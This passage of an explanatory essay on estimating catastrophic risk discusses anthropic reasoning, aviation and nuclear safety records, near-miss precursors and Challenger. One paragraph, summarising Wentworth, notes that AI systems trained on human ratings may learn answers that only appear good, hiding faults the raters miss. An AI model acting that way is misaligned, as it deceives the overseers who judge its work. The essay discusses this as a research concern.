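If Jack had ignored survival, he would have compared the 32 low-risk planets that had one eruption with the 48 high-risk ones and still reached 60 per cent, because fatal eruptions halve both numbers and leave their ratio unchanged. He gets a different answer only if he corrects for the missing histories but forgets that his survival is evidence. He would then start from 50 per cent and end at 71 per cent.

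The same mistake explains the figure of 5.5. If Jack knew that the chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, he should expect to find eruptions in about 1 period out of 11, but finding them that often doesn't mean the chance is probably 1 in 2. When nine eruptions in ten are fatal, life has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of lasting 22 periods at an eruption rate of 1 in 2, and about a 15 per cent chance at a rate of 1 in 11.

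Thomas finds a similar error in the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans had become observers, but this is evidence that extinction is rare. Once Thomas includes this evidence, their correction disappears and the original limits stand. For vacuum decay, he replaces Tegmark and Bostrom's bound of 2.5 billion years with a simple survival bound of 4.5 billion years, also at 95 per cent confidence.

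### Reasoning from one's own existence

The calculation for the coin is ordinary probability. It is harder to tell whether that calculation applies to Jack, because fatal eruptions, unlike Gemma's barking, affect how many people ever live.

Philosophers disagree about how the number of people should affect such reasoning. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. This leads to the doomsday argument, in which being born early in human history is evidence that humanity will not last long, because an early birth would be less surprising if few people ever lived. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) explains that this completely cancels the doomsday argument. But the self-indication assumption also seems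 to justify being almost certain that the universe is enormous without any astronomical evidence, which many people consider absurd.

Thomas's reply would therefore be much less convincing if it implicitly depended on the self-indication assumption. In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether the reply did. A commenter called trammell answered that it did not, using the example of a world where the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10.

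Suppose one person lives in each year, and the world can last at most two years. Under both the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, someone in the second year should lower their probability for the higher of two possible risk levels from 50 per cent to 36 per cent. If the world might last a third year, the self-sampling assumption gives 40 per cent, while the self-indication assumption still gives 36. The gap comes from the doomsday argument, because the two assumptions differ in how they account for people who might live later. Under both, survival is still evidence of a lower risk.

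Thomas needs an assumption of his own, which he expects to be controversial. He assumes that someone in ordinary circumstances who knows that a coin has a chance *p* of landing heads should expect heads with probability *p*, even if the result affects how many people will live. The assumption seems reasonable, because otherwise nobody could interpret a coin toss without first working out its effects on the world's population. He declines to say what someone should believe if they had no idea who or when they were.

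The last step is to show that it doesn't matter that Jack's own life depended on the volcano. Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time, faces no risk of extinction and knows everything that Jack knows about the Earth. She would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died, so nobody would say that the anthropic shadow affects her estimate. The only relevant difference in their evidence is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Given everything they both know, being Jack and being Jill are equally likely whatever the value of *P*, so Jack should give the same estimate as Jill.

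Survivors who dismiss their survival as evidence because they could not have observed the alternative would make bad decisions. Suppose each of the 130 surviving planets in the table had one inhabitant, who had not seen the geological record and could move to a planet of the other kind. Anyone who thought survival was no evidence would see no reason to stay. If they all stayed, about 23 would die in the next period, compared with about 29 if they all moved.

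The shadow can still arise under special conditions. Suppose many inhabited planets share the same unknown risk, so some observers will survive whether the risk is high or low. Suppose also that Jack treats himself as randomly picked from only the people alive after exactly two periods. He then learns nothing about the risk from having survived, and he ends up at 71 per cent, as expected under the shadow. But this choice of group is arbitrary, and it is hard to say who on another planet would count as living at the same stage of history.

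Counting a wider group weakens the effect. Suppose each planet has one person at the start and one after each period it survives. If Jack counts all of them, he gets 65 per cent. If he also includes a very large population whose size does not depend on eruptions, he gets back to almost 60 per cent. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) reports a similar result for life elsewhere in the universe, where the choice of group makes no substantive difference as long as the group is large enough.

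The wider dispute continues in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which concerns the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The paper accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world but denies that this explains why there is life at all. Its argument assumes that existence sometimes needs explaining. Thomas's conclusion about risk doesn't depend on a general theory of existence, and it seems likely to be right in ordinary cases.

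### Short records of new technologies

For most technological risks, the anthropic shadow would make little difference even if Thomas were wrong. It hides only histories that leave no observers, and most of the disasters people fear from technology would leave some. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving a type of catastrophe, the method of Ćirković and colleagues would imply that a low observed rate understated the true rate by only about a tenth. A nuclear war in the past 80 years would probably have left survivors, so the absence of one is evidence about the risk whether or not Thomas is right.

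The dispute matters most for catastrophes that would certainly kill everyone, and even for those it matters much less when the record is short. Suppose the yearly risk of such a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After 80 years of survival, someone who agrees with Thomas should put the chance of the higher risk at 33 per cent, while someone who thinks survival is no evidence should leave it at 50 per cent. After five years, the two answers are 49 per cent and 50 per cent.

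## How feedback from failures makes designs safe

Investigating a failure can show engineers what to change in every machine of the same kind. Airliners became reliable largely in this way. Counting failures is a slow way to find out how safe a design is, and it doesn't make the design safer.

### How airliners became reliable

The usual standard for safety-critical systems in airliners is a billion hours between failures. That is far too long to test directly, so manufacturers test individual parts and use mathematical models to combine the results. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues that these calculations can't support such a strong conclusion, because nobody can be sure that the tests and models resemble real flight in every way that matters. Yet airlines have now flown most types of airliner long enough to check the predictions, which have usually been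 right.

Downer argues that regulators really depend on how earlier aircraft have performed, not on the calculations. They check that the proposed changes will do no harm and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. This works only if manufacturers change a design so little that the service record of earlier versions still applies, a practice Downer calls design stability. For example, computerised flight controls and composite materials were expected to save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades. Air forces accept more danger in return for an advantage in combat, so their experience served as an unofficial test programme for the airlines.

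A stable design and a long record are enough to predict reliability, even when it is poor. To improve it, engineers also have to investigate failures and correct the causes. Their findings are often very specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets in salty air, and a new design can make them useless. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid large design changes.

Downer explains in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that reliability becomes harder to improve as it rises. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must allow for conditions that arise about once in 10,000 hours. To make it ten times as reliable, they must allow for conditions ten times as rare, which they are less likely to have imagined or met in a test. Billions of hours of service eventually expose some of the conditions they missed.

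In 1988, about twenty years after the Boeing 737 entered service, an accident showed that its designers had been wrong about how its metal skin would fail. They had divided the skin into ten-inch panels with straps around them to stop cracks from spreading. If the skin tore, one panel was supposed to flap open and release the cabin pressure safely, and the design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. But on Aloha Airlines Flight 243, corrosion and fatigue had weakened the skin so much that an 18-foot strip tore away. One flight attendant died, and the pilots managed to land. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a belief engineers had good reasons to hold turns out to be false. Downer expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative designs.

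This account depends on deciding which changes are small, which is difficult. Downer mentions research in which many aviation engineers described composite materials as a radical innovation, and he takes their view as a sign of how cautious the industry is. But if a change counts as small because it turned out well, design stability explains very little. Regulators have to judge the size of a change beforehand, and Downer admits that they can't define a "light modification" perfectly. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as an update of a familiar airliner. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic software that was new to the 737 repeatedly pushed the nose down.

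### The Comet losses

Downer's examples of learning from failure include the de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft that became the first jet airliner in 1952. He writes that two Comets crashed in 1953 and 1954 because their rectangular windows concentrated stress at the corners, and that airliners have had oval windows ever since. The official inquiry report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), supports his main point but not all the details.

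Three Comets broke up in the air. The first broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953, and an Indian court blamed the storm. The other two crashed into the Mediterranean in 1954, near Elba in January and near Naples in April. The British inquiry covered these two and found no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian verdict on the first. The American regulator, the FAA, later reviewed all three. Its *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* in places treats Calcutta as another fatigue failure, but notes that the official cause has always been the storm.

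Investigators traced the Elba crash to metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading. The first fracture was in the cabin roof, beside a window that covered a radio aerial, and probably started at a bolt hole near the corner. The inquiry concluded that the stress around the windows and other openings was too high for the cabin to last. The squarish shape of the windows, which the FAA blames, can't have been the only problem. The later Comet 2 had rounded windows, and in tests its cracks started at rivet holes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*.

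De Havilland had tested the Comet more severely than the rules required, raising the pressure in a test section of the cabin to twice the working level instead of one and a third times. In 1953, with the Comet already in service, its engineers used the same section to test for fatigue. It lasted about 16,000 more pressure cycles, well beyond the 10,000 flights they expected of each aircraft. But the Comet that crashed near Elba had made only 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one that crashed near Naples only 900.

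The earlier strength test had made the fatigue test misleading. At double pressure, the metal near the window corners stretched permanently, which reduced the stress there when the engineers later applied normal pressure. The test section was therefore more resistant to fatigue than any Comet that carried passengers. The inquiry considered this at least part of the explanation for the misleading result. It also noted that the section was only the front of a cabin, with a stiff bulkhead near the windows that may have changed the stresses around them.

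This test result also misled the investigators of the first crash. After that crash, near Elba, the airline stopped its Comet services, and a committee looked for possible causes. De Havilland's designers thought their fatigue test had removed any doubt about the cabin, and the committee considered fire the most likely cause. Engineers made changes "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", and passenger flights resumed on 23 March 1954. Sixteen days later, the Naples crash killed 21 people.

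Investigators then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized the cabin. The cabin burst at a window corner after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including 1,230 real ones. Meanwhile, the Royal Navy was recovering the Elba wreckage from the seabed, and an Italian fishing boat brought up the piece of roof where the fracture had begun. In 1956, British regulators began requiring fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

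The Elba crash proved that something was wrong with the Comet, but to find the cause, engineers needed a second crash in similar circumstances, a great deal of wreckage and a spare aircraft to destroy. The answer was useful well beyond the Comet. The FAA says the whole industry learned from that aircraft how pressurised cabins fatigue. Some lessons from failure therefore apply more widely than Downer suggests. But the industry still had more to learn. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) begins with the Comet and goes on to four more structural failures, ending with Aloha 34 years later.

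### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Downer argues that the success of airliners shows that engineers learned to make one kind of aircraft safe, not that they know how to make complex technologies safe in general. With a very different design, they would have to start almost from the beginning.

Concorde was such a design. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of other airliners, and needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and by Downer's count they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. One of those flights ended in a fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

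One crash gives a very uncertain rate. Let *λ* be the number of crashes one would expect in 50,000 flights. The upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of *λ* that would give only a 2.5 per cent chance of a record this good, with one crash or none:

e^(−*λ*)(1 + *λ*) = 0.025, so *λ* is about 5.57.

The lower end is the value that would give only a 2.5 per cent chance of a record this bad, with at least one crash:

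1 − e^(−*λ*) = 0.025, so *λ* is about 0.025.

Dividing both by 50,000 gives a range from 1 crash in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million, a 220-fold difference.

Suppose, as a round figure, that ordinary jets at the time had one fatal crash per million flights. An equally safe aircraft would have had about a 5 per cent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights, and one ten times as dangerous would have had a 39 per cent chance. Exactly one crash is about six times as likely for the more dangerous aircraft as for the equally safe one. Concorde was probably more dangerous than other airliners, as Downer claims, but its record can't show by how much. On the day before the crash, Concorde had had no fatal crashes, which by the rule of three ruled out only rates above about 1 in 17,000 flights.

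The Comet is better evidence that new designs can be dangerous. By April 1954, Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, or roughly 8,000 flights. Even without counting the Calcutta crash, two break-ups in 8,000 flights suggest a risk of between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 1,100 per flight. Even the lowest risk in that range would be intolerable in an airliner today. The Soviet Tu-144, a supersonic airliner, made only 55 passenger flights and crashed twice, though neither crash was on a passenger flight.

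Downer also draws a contrast with nuclear power. He and Ramana considered reactors too few and too varied to test claims about meltdown rates. He calculates that even if the roughly 400 reactors working in early 2011 had all run without an accident since the dawn of the nuclear age, their record would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. The size of the shortfall depends on the rate required. Four hundred reactors running since 1954 would have accumulated about 23,000 reactor-years by 2011. By the rule of three, demonstrating a core damage rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year takes 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, so this hypothetical record would be nearly long enough. It would be more than a hundred times too short to demonstrate a rate below 1 in a million.

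The real record is also divided among many designs. Some reactors are cooled by pressurised water, some by boiling water and some by gas. Each type has several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts often said that the accidents had little relevance to reactors elsewhere. Downer replies that, if so, one design's years without accidents can't count in favour of another design either.

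Reactors could be more uniform than this. France built most of its fleet to a few standard designs, which makes experience at one plant more useful at the others. Reactors of the same design may also share a hidden flaw. Airlines run that risk too, but they have far more flights in which to discover the flaw, and grounding a type of aircraft for a few months harms a country much less than shutting down most of its electricity supply.

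### What the safety record of existing designs leaves out

Most of the technologies people see around them have already been through feedback from failures. Manufacturers have corrected some dangerous designs and withdrawn others, so the remaining designs are much safer than a typical first version.

Suppose manufacturers introduce 100 new aircraft designs, and 20 have a hidden flaw that causes a crash once in 3,000 flights. The other 80 crash once in a million flights. If airlines fly them all equally often, the average at first is about one crash in 15,000 flights. Once crashes have revealed the flaws and engineers have fixed or scrapped those designs, the average falls to one in a million. Anyone who used the later figure to predict the safety of a new design would underestimate the danger nearly seventyfold.

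This differs from an observation selection effect, because plenty of people survived to record the early crashes. Anyone who makes this mistake can correct it by looking up what happened when each design was new. The same selection weakens the argument from past technologies, because the familiar ones became safe partly through what people learned from their accidents.

Engineers start each design with some knowledge from earlier ones. The designers of later jets knew about the Comet, and a first version today may be much safer than a first version in 1952. How much safer depends on how much of the old knowledge still applies, which is hard to judge when the technology is very new.

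### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies as a whole become safer through trial and error. He contrasted anticipation, in which people try to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, in which they cope with dangers that have appeared and learn from them. He thought governments relied too much on anticipation. If regulators require a guarantee against error before every trial, they will allow very few trials, and people will learn very little.

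Part of his case is that the same thing is often both safe and dangerous. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the rest of the week. Similarly, a new medicine might kill ten people a year and save a hundred. If regulators approve it, everyone can see the ten deaths. If they ban it, 90 more people die each year, but nobody can identify them or blame the ban.

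Wildavsky also argued that people can imagine far more dangers than they can prevent. Money spent on the wrong ones is not available for the dangers that turn out to be real, whereas general resources such as wealth, knowledge and good communications are useful in almost any emergency. Precautions can even create new dangers. The book has a chapter on nuclear plants, for example, which questions whether adding more and more safety devices makes them safer. (Weinberg, by contrast, had mostly approved of the layers of safety systems on American reactors.)

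Wildavsky set limits on this argument. He valued trial and error as a way to avoid large dangers by accepting small ones, and he wanted many independent people to run the trials so that no single mistake would affect everyone. He also accepted that anticipation is better when people can predict a danger accurately and know how to prevent it. Vaccination against a familiar disease would meet both conditions.

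The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected to this approach in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), an article on nuclear power that Wildavsky discusses. Goodin argued that trial and error is appropriate only if there is good reason to expect small errors, and only if people can recognise and correct them promptly. He thought nuclear power met neither condition, because some accidents could be catastrophic and the effects of radiation might take many years to appear.

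Wildavsky replied that nobody can guarantee that an error will be small, so Goodin's conditions would rule out almost anything new. This is a good reply to a demand for guarantees, but it is much weaker when people have a specific reason to think that an error could be unlimited. Resilience requires survivors with enough resources to recover, yet Wildavsky recommends it most strongly for dangers that people can neither predict nor prevent, some of which might leave no survivors.

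Trial and error therefore seems the right default for technologies that fail locally. How far to rely on it for other technologies depends on how confident anyone can be that their failures will stay local. We can't infer that from the method's past success, because the record includes only errors that people survived.

### Collingridge on keeping technologies correctable

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, addressed the second of Goodin's conditions in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many other things depend on it that change has become slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

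Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to expect mistakes and to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Such technologies generally have small units, short construction times and a working alternative.

When plants take longer to build, a company starts more of them before it can discover a flaw in the design. Suppose a company starts building ten plants a year, and a serious flaw appears only after the first one has run for five years. If each plant takes one year to build, the company will have started about 60 by the time the flaw appears. If each takes ten years, it will have started about 150, most of them with the flaw.

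This advice is compatible with keeping a design stable. Airlines and manufacturers have depended on the same basic type of aircraft for some seventy years, but they can still correct its details. An airline can ground a fleet within a day, as one did with the Comet, and engineers can replace a faulty part without changing the rest of the aircraft. These corrections accumulate because the overall design stays the same.

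Keeping a technology correctable costs money, because companies have to maintain alternatives they may never need. It also can't prevent a catastrophe that happens all at once. Nobody could recall a self-replicating organism after it had spread around the world, even if it were cheap to stop making new ones.

One of Collingridge's cases was lead in petrol. By the time people seriously worried about its effects on the public, car makers had designed engines that needed high-octane fuel, and oil companies had built refineries that relied on lead to produce it. Removing the lead meant changing both. Leaded petrol also lasted so long because for decades hardly anyone could see the harm.

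### When harm occurs but nobody learns

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, discusses failures of this kind in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He uses "iterative design" to mean building something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He accepts that this works well in most fields, but is concerned that it can fail even if everyone survives the first mistake. His essay therefore covers more cases than the argument that a dangerous technology must work on its first critical try.

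Attempts to correct faults sometimes hide them. If a manager punishes engineers for every fault they report, the engineers may build better machines or report fewer faults, and the manager's records will show fewer faults either way. Wentworth sees a similar danger in AI systems trained on human ratings of their answers. This training rewards answers that seem good to the raters, including answers with faults the raters miss.

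In other cases, nobody is hiding anything, but people don't know what to look for. Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works perfectly, but people realise only later that the design also makes it easy to build a bomb. Tests of the generator's power output and running costs would never have revealed this, because nobody had thought to ask about weapons.

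Leaded petrol shows how feedback can work for one kind of harm and fail for another. In 1921, chemists at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Drivers could hear the difference immediately. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 several workers died at plants making the compound. Investigators noticed the deaths because they were sudden and happened in a few factories. The manufacturer then suspended sales, but a government committee found no good reason for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926 with new safety rules.

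The harm to the public was much harder to see. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that American children with a lot of lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than children with little. No parent or teacher could notice a four-point difference in one child, because children's scores typically vary by about 15 points for other reasons. A study needs about 220 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this size. It also needs children with little exposure, who are hard to find when nearly every car burns leaded petrol.

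Wentworth argues that if people can see a problem and keep trying to fix it, they will probably succeed without special help. Most of the remaining danger lies in problems where this process fails, so he thinks researchers should concentrate on those.

One reply is that feedback comes in degrees. The public took half a century to learn about the harm from leaded petrol, and better measurements could have shortened the delay. The Comet airliner is an intermediate case, because the first crash was obvious but its cause was not. Many problems that seem invisible may only be hard to detect, and research that makes them easier to detect could be more useful than research that assumes they will stay hidden.

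Even where feedback is available, it does not work automatically, as the many unfinished accident reports in aviation show. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Downer considers this more worrying than a typical airliner failure because it was so ordinary. Manufacturers had known for decades how to secure bolts, and he suspects Boeing had become less willing to make the expensive and unglamorous choices that reliability requires.

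Wentworth could fairly answer that some feedback comes too late to help. Learning about a harm after fifty years is useful if the harm has been gradual and people can still stop it. Countries eventually stopped using leaded petrol in cars, with Algeria the last in 2021, and children born since have been better off. But if a technology's damage becomes irreversible after ten years, evidence that takes fifty years to collect comes too late.

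## Near misses and small failures as warnings

A precursor is a near miss or partial failure that completes some of the steps towards a catastrophe. Precursors are more common than catastrophes, and people survive to study them, so they can provide a warning even when the catastrophe itself has never happened.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve about twenty minutes later, and because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, the core survived. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could be far worse, but the warning never reached the operators of similar reactors. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake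 at nearly full power, and about half the core melted.

Other severe failures have had milder versions. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, by the risk consultant Epstein, describes the engineer Herb Hecht's study of well-tested software. All the software that failed when three rare events coincided had also failed, perhaps less severely, with two. Three-quarters of the software that failed with two had also failed with one. These figures show how often severe failures have precursors, not how often precursors lead to severe failures. They therefore don't support Epstein's inference that a first rare failure in a well-run plant has a good chance of being the start of a severe accident.

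### From precursors to an accident rate

To estimate how often a catastrophe will happen, analysts multiply the rate of precursors by the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. Suppose a group of reactors has 20 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a meltdown. That makes 0.02 expected meltdowns per 1,000 reactor-years, or one per 50,000. If some precursors are more serious than others, analysts add up their individual chances instead.

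By the rule of three, 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only rates above about one in 333 reactor-years. The estimate from precursors looks far more informative, but it depends on a 1 in 1,000 chance that a precursor leads to a meltdown, a figure nobody observed. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the rate is one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the rate is one in 500,000.

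The precursor data alone can't show which figure is right. None of the 20 precursors became a meltdown, but at 95 per cent confidence that rules out only a chance of meltdown above about 14 per cent per precursor. A 14 per cent chance would mean one meltdown in 360 reactor-years, almost the same bound as the rule of three gave without any precursors. The rest of the apparent improvement comes from a model.

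After a near miss, analysts usually mark the failed parts on a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. This estimate is better grounded than one made from scratch because the first steps toward an accident actually happened. But it leaves out any way for the remaining safeguards to fail that is missing from the fault tree.

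Minarick and Kukielka (1982) made the first large estimate of this kind. Using American reactor reports from 1969 to 1979, they estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The nuclear industry objected that their model gave operators and backup systems too little credit. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, though even the lower rate implies about seven. Either the estimate was too high or reactors became much safer after Three Mile Island, and we can't tell which from the record alone.

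### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made such calculations routinely since 1979. Plants must report certain faults and events, and NRC analysts estimate how close the more serious ones came to damaging a core. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the chance that it would lead to core damage. For a fault such as a broken generator, they calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if it raised that chance by at least 1 in a million. A precursor is "important" if the calculated chance or increase is at least 1 in 10,000.

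*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted ten precursors in 2024, nine of them from 165 plant reports and one from an inspection. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. (The NRC published the next edition, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report*, in June 2026.) Cruder measures can leave nothing to count. For example, the NRC found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in the 2025 fiscal year met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", one that matters for public health or safety.

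The number of precursors depends partly on the NRC's threshold for counting them. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana cut outside power to one of its sets of safety equipment. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the event didn't count as a precursor. The threshold for such events varies from plant to plant, and a loss of outside power at South Texas in July did count, at 4 in a million.

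Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 per cent of the total risk. If analysts had underestimated those two tenfold, the true total would be almost seven times the published figure. If they had overestimated them tenfold, it would be about 40 per cent of that figure. The result of ten years of counting therefore depends largely on how well the model represents two events.

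Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that plant operators' risk management and NRC oversight are working. This is weak evidence, because there are only about seven precursors a year and a considerable increase could look like chance. For example, failures of emergency diesel generators, which run the cooling pumps when outside power fails, produced 16 precursors in the latest three years. That ties the programme's record, yet the statistical test shows no significant trend. The reactors at Fukushima lost outside power and nearly all their generators on the same day, so the generator failures seem to deserve more attention than the flat total alone would justify.

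### Nuclear false alarms

Nuclear war also has possible precursors. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data simulating one had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

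On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

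In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) examined 13 occasions when they believed states had come close to using nuclear weapons, and credited individual judgement and luck for the fact that none were used. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, replied that safeguards and cautious leaders had generally worked as intended. Both sides accept that false alarms happened, but they disagree about the chance that each one would have led to war, the same unobserved number as in the reactor calculation. Surviving ten alarms this serious would rule out only chances above about 26 per cent per alarm.

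The details of each near miss are more useful than the number of near misses. The 1979 alarm is fairly good evidence that the safeguards worked, because comparing the warning with independent sensors was the planned response. The 1983 alarm is harder to interpret. Petrov relied on his own judgement, and he later suggested that colleagues with purely military training might have reported a real attack. But his superiors would still have had to believe the report, and the ground radars would soon have contradicted the satellites.

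Safeguards can also create dangers. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan (1993) found that systems meant to make nuclear forces safer had sometimes caused near accidents. He had expected a much safer record.

A false alarm in calm times is a poor guide to one in a crisis, when officers have more reason to believe the warning. Petrov's alarm came at a very tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The most dangerous alarm would probably come during a war or a confrontation, but few of the recorded alarms did.

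### Near misses as reassurance

People often feel safer after a near miss. In Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants operated a simulated Mars rover with a severe dust storm in the forecast. They could stop and protect the rover or keep driving, and all of them knew that driving through a severe storm carried a 40 per cent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Some also learned that the rover had already driven through such storms unharmed. About three-quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with about 13 per cent of the others.

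Those who knew about the earlier storms felt that the same 40 per cent probability was less dangerous, but they had not calculated a lower one. In another experiment, participants judged a project manager who had skipped a safety check on a spacecraft. They rated him about as highly when only luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when the mission failed, although he had made the same decisions in all three cases.

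Some reassurance can be reasonable when the risk is unknown. If the chance of wheel failure in each storm were equally likely to be 10 or 40 per cent, getting through three storms should raise the probability of the lower figure to 77 per cent. Organisations rarely know the true rate, so a manager who relaxes after a near miss isn't always making a mistake. But the rover's operators already knew the rate, so they learned nothing more about it from the earlier storms.

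The description of a near miss also affects how cautious people become. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became less cautious when a near miss seemed to show that a system could cope, but more cautious when the description drew attention to how nearly the harm had happened.

### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters leaked. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas inside, and in the original design the gas was not supposed to damage them. But after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring, and they found more damage after later flights.

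In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch up to then, engineers found that hot gas had got past a primary O-ring. The deepest erosion was about a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring would still seal unless cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning. If an engineer designs a bridge to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong". Nobody understood why some flights had more erosion than others, so nobody could know that the erosion on the next flight would stop a third of the way through.

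On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53 °F (12 °C). NASA managers disputed the evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. Rings had been damaged on warm flights as well as cold ones, so comparing only the flights with damage showed no clear effect of temperature.

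The commission also looked at the flights without damage. Damaged rings were found on only three of the 20 flights at 66 °F or warmer, but on all four at 63 °F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used the data available before the launch to estimate at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31 °F, compared with about 2 per cent at 60 °F.

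Feynman also asked how likely NASA was to lose a shuttle. Managers put the risk at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were little help in choosing between the estimates, since even at 1 in 100 there was a 79 per cent chance of 24 flights without a loss. The damaged rings were much better evidence of the risk, but managers had taken them as a reason for confidence. By the time the shuttle was retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

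In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers had also approved flights with eroded rings, each time treating a little more damage as normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The contrast between wise engineers and reckless managers is therefore a little too simple. The rings also stand out more in hindsight, because the shuttle had hundreds of other critical parts. But NASA made a similar mistake with the foam that regularly broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. Many flights survived this before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

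### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Another approach is to count events of different sizes and extend the pattern to sizes nobody has yet seen. This works well for earthquakes. They become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, so counts of small earthquakes help predict how often large ones will occur.

Many kinds of loss have heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would predict. A simple version is the power law. If *m* is the smallest size counted, the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is

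(*x*/*m*)^(−*α*),

where a smaller *α* means a heavier tail. Suppose *α* is 1 and there have been 100 accidents costing over $1 million. One would expect about ten of them to cost over $10 million and one to cost over $100 million. The expected number above $1 billion is 0.1, so such an accident would be unusual but hardly astonishing.

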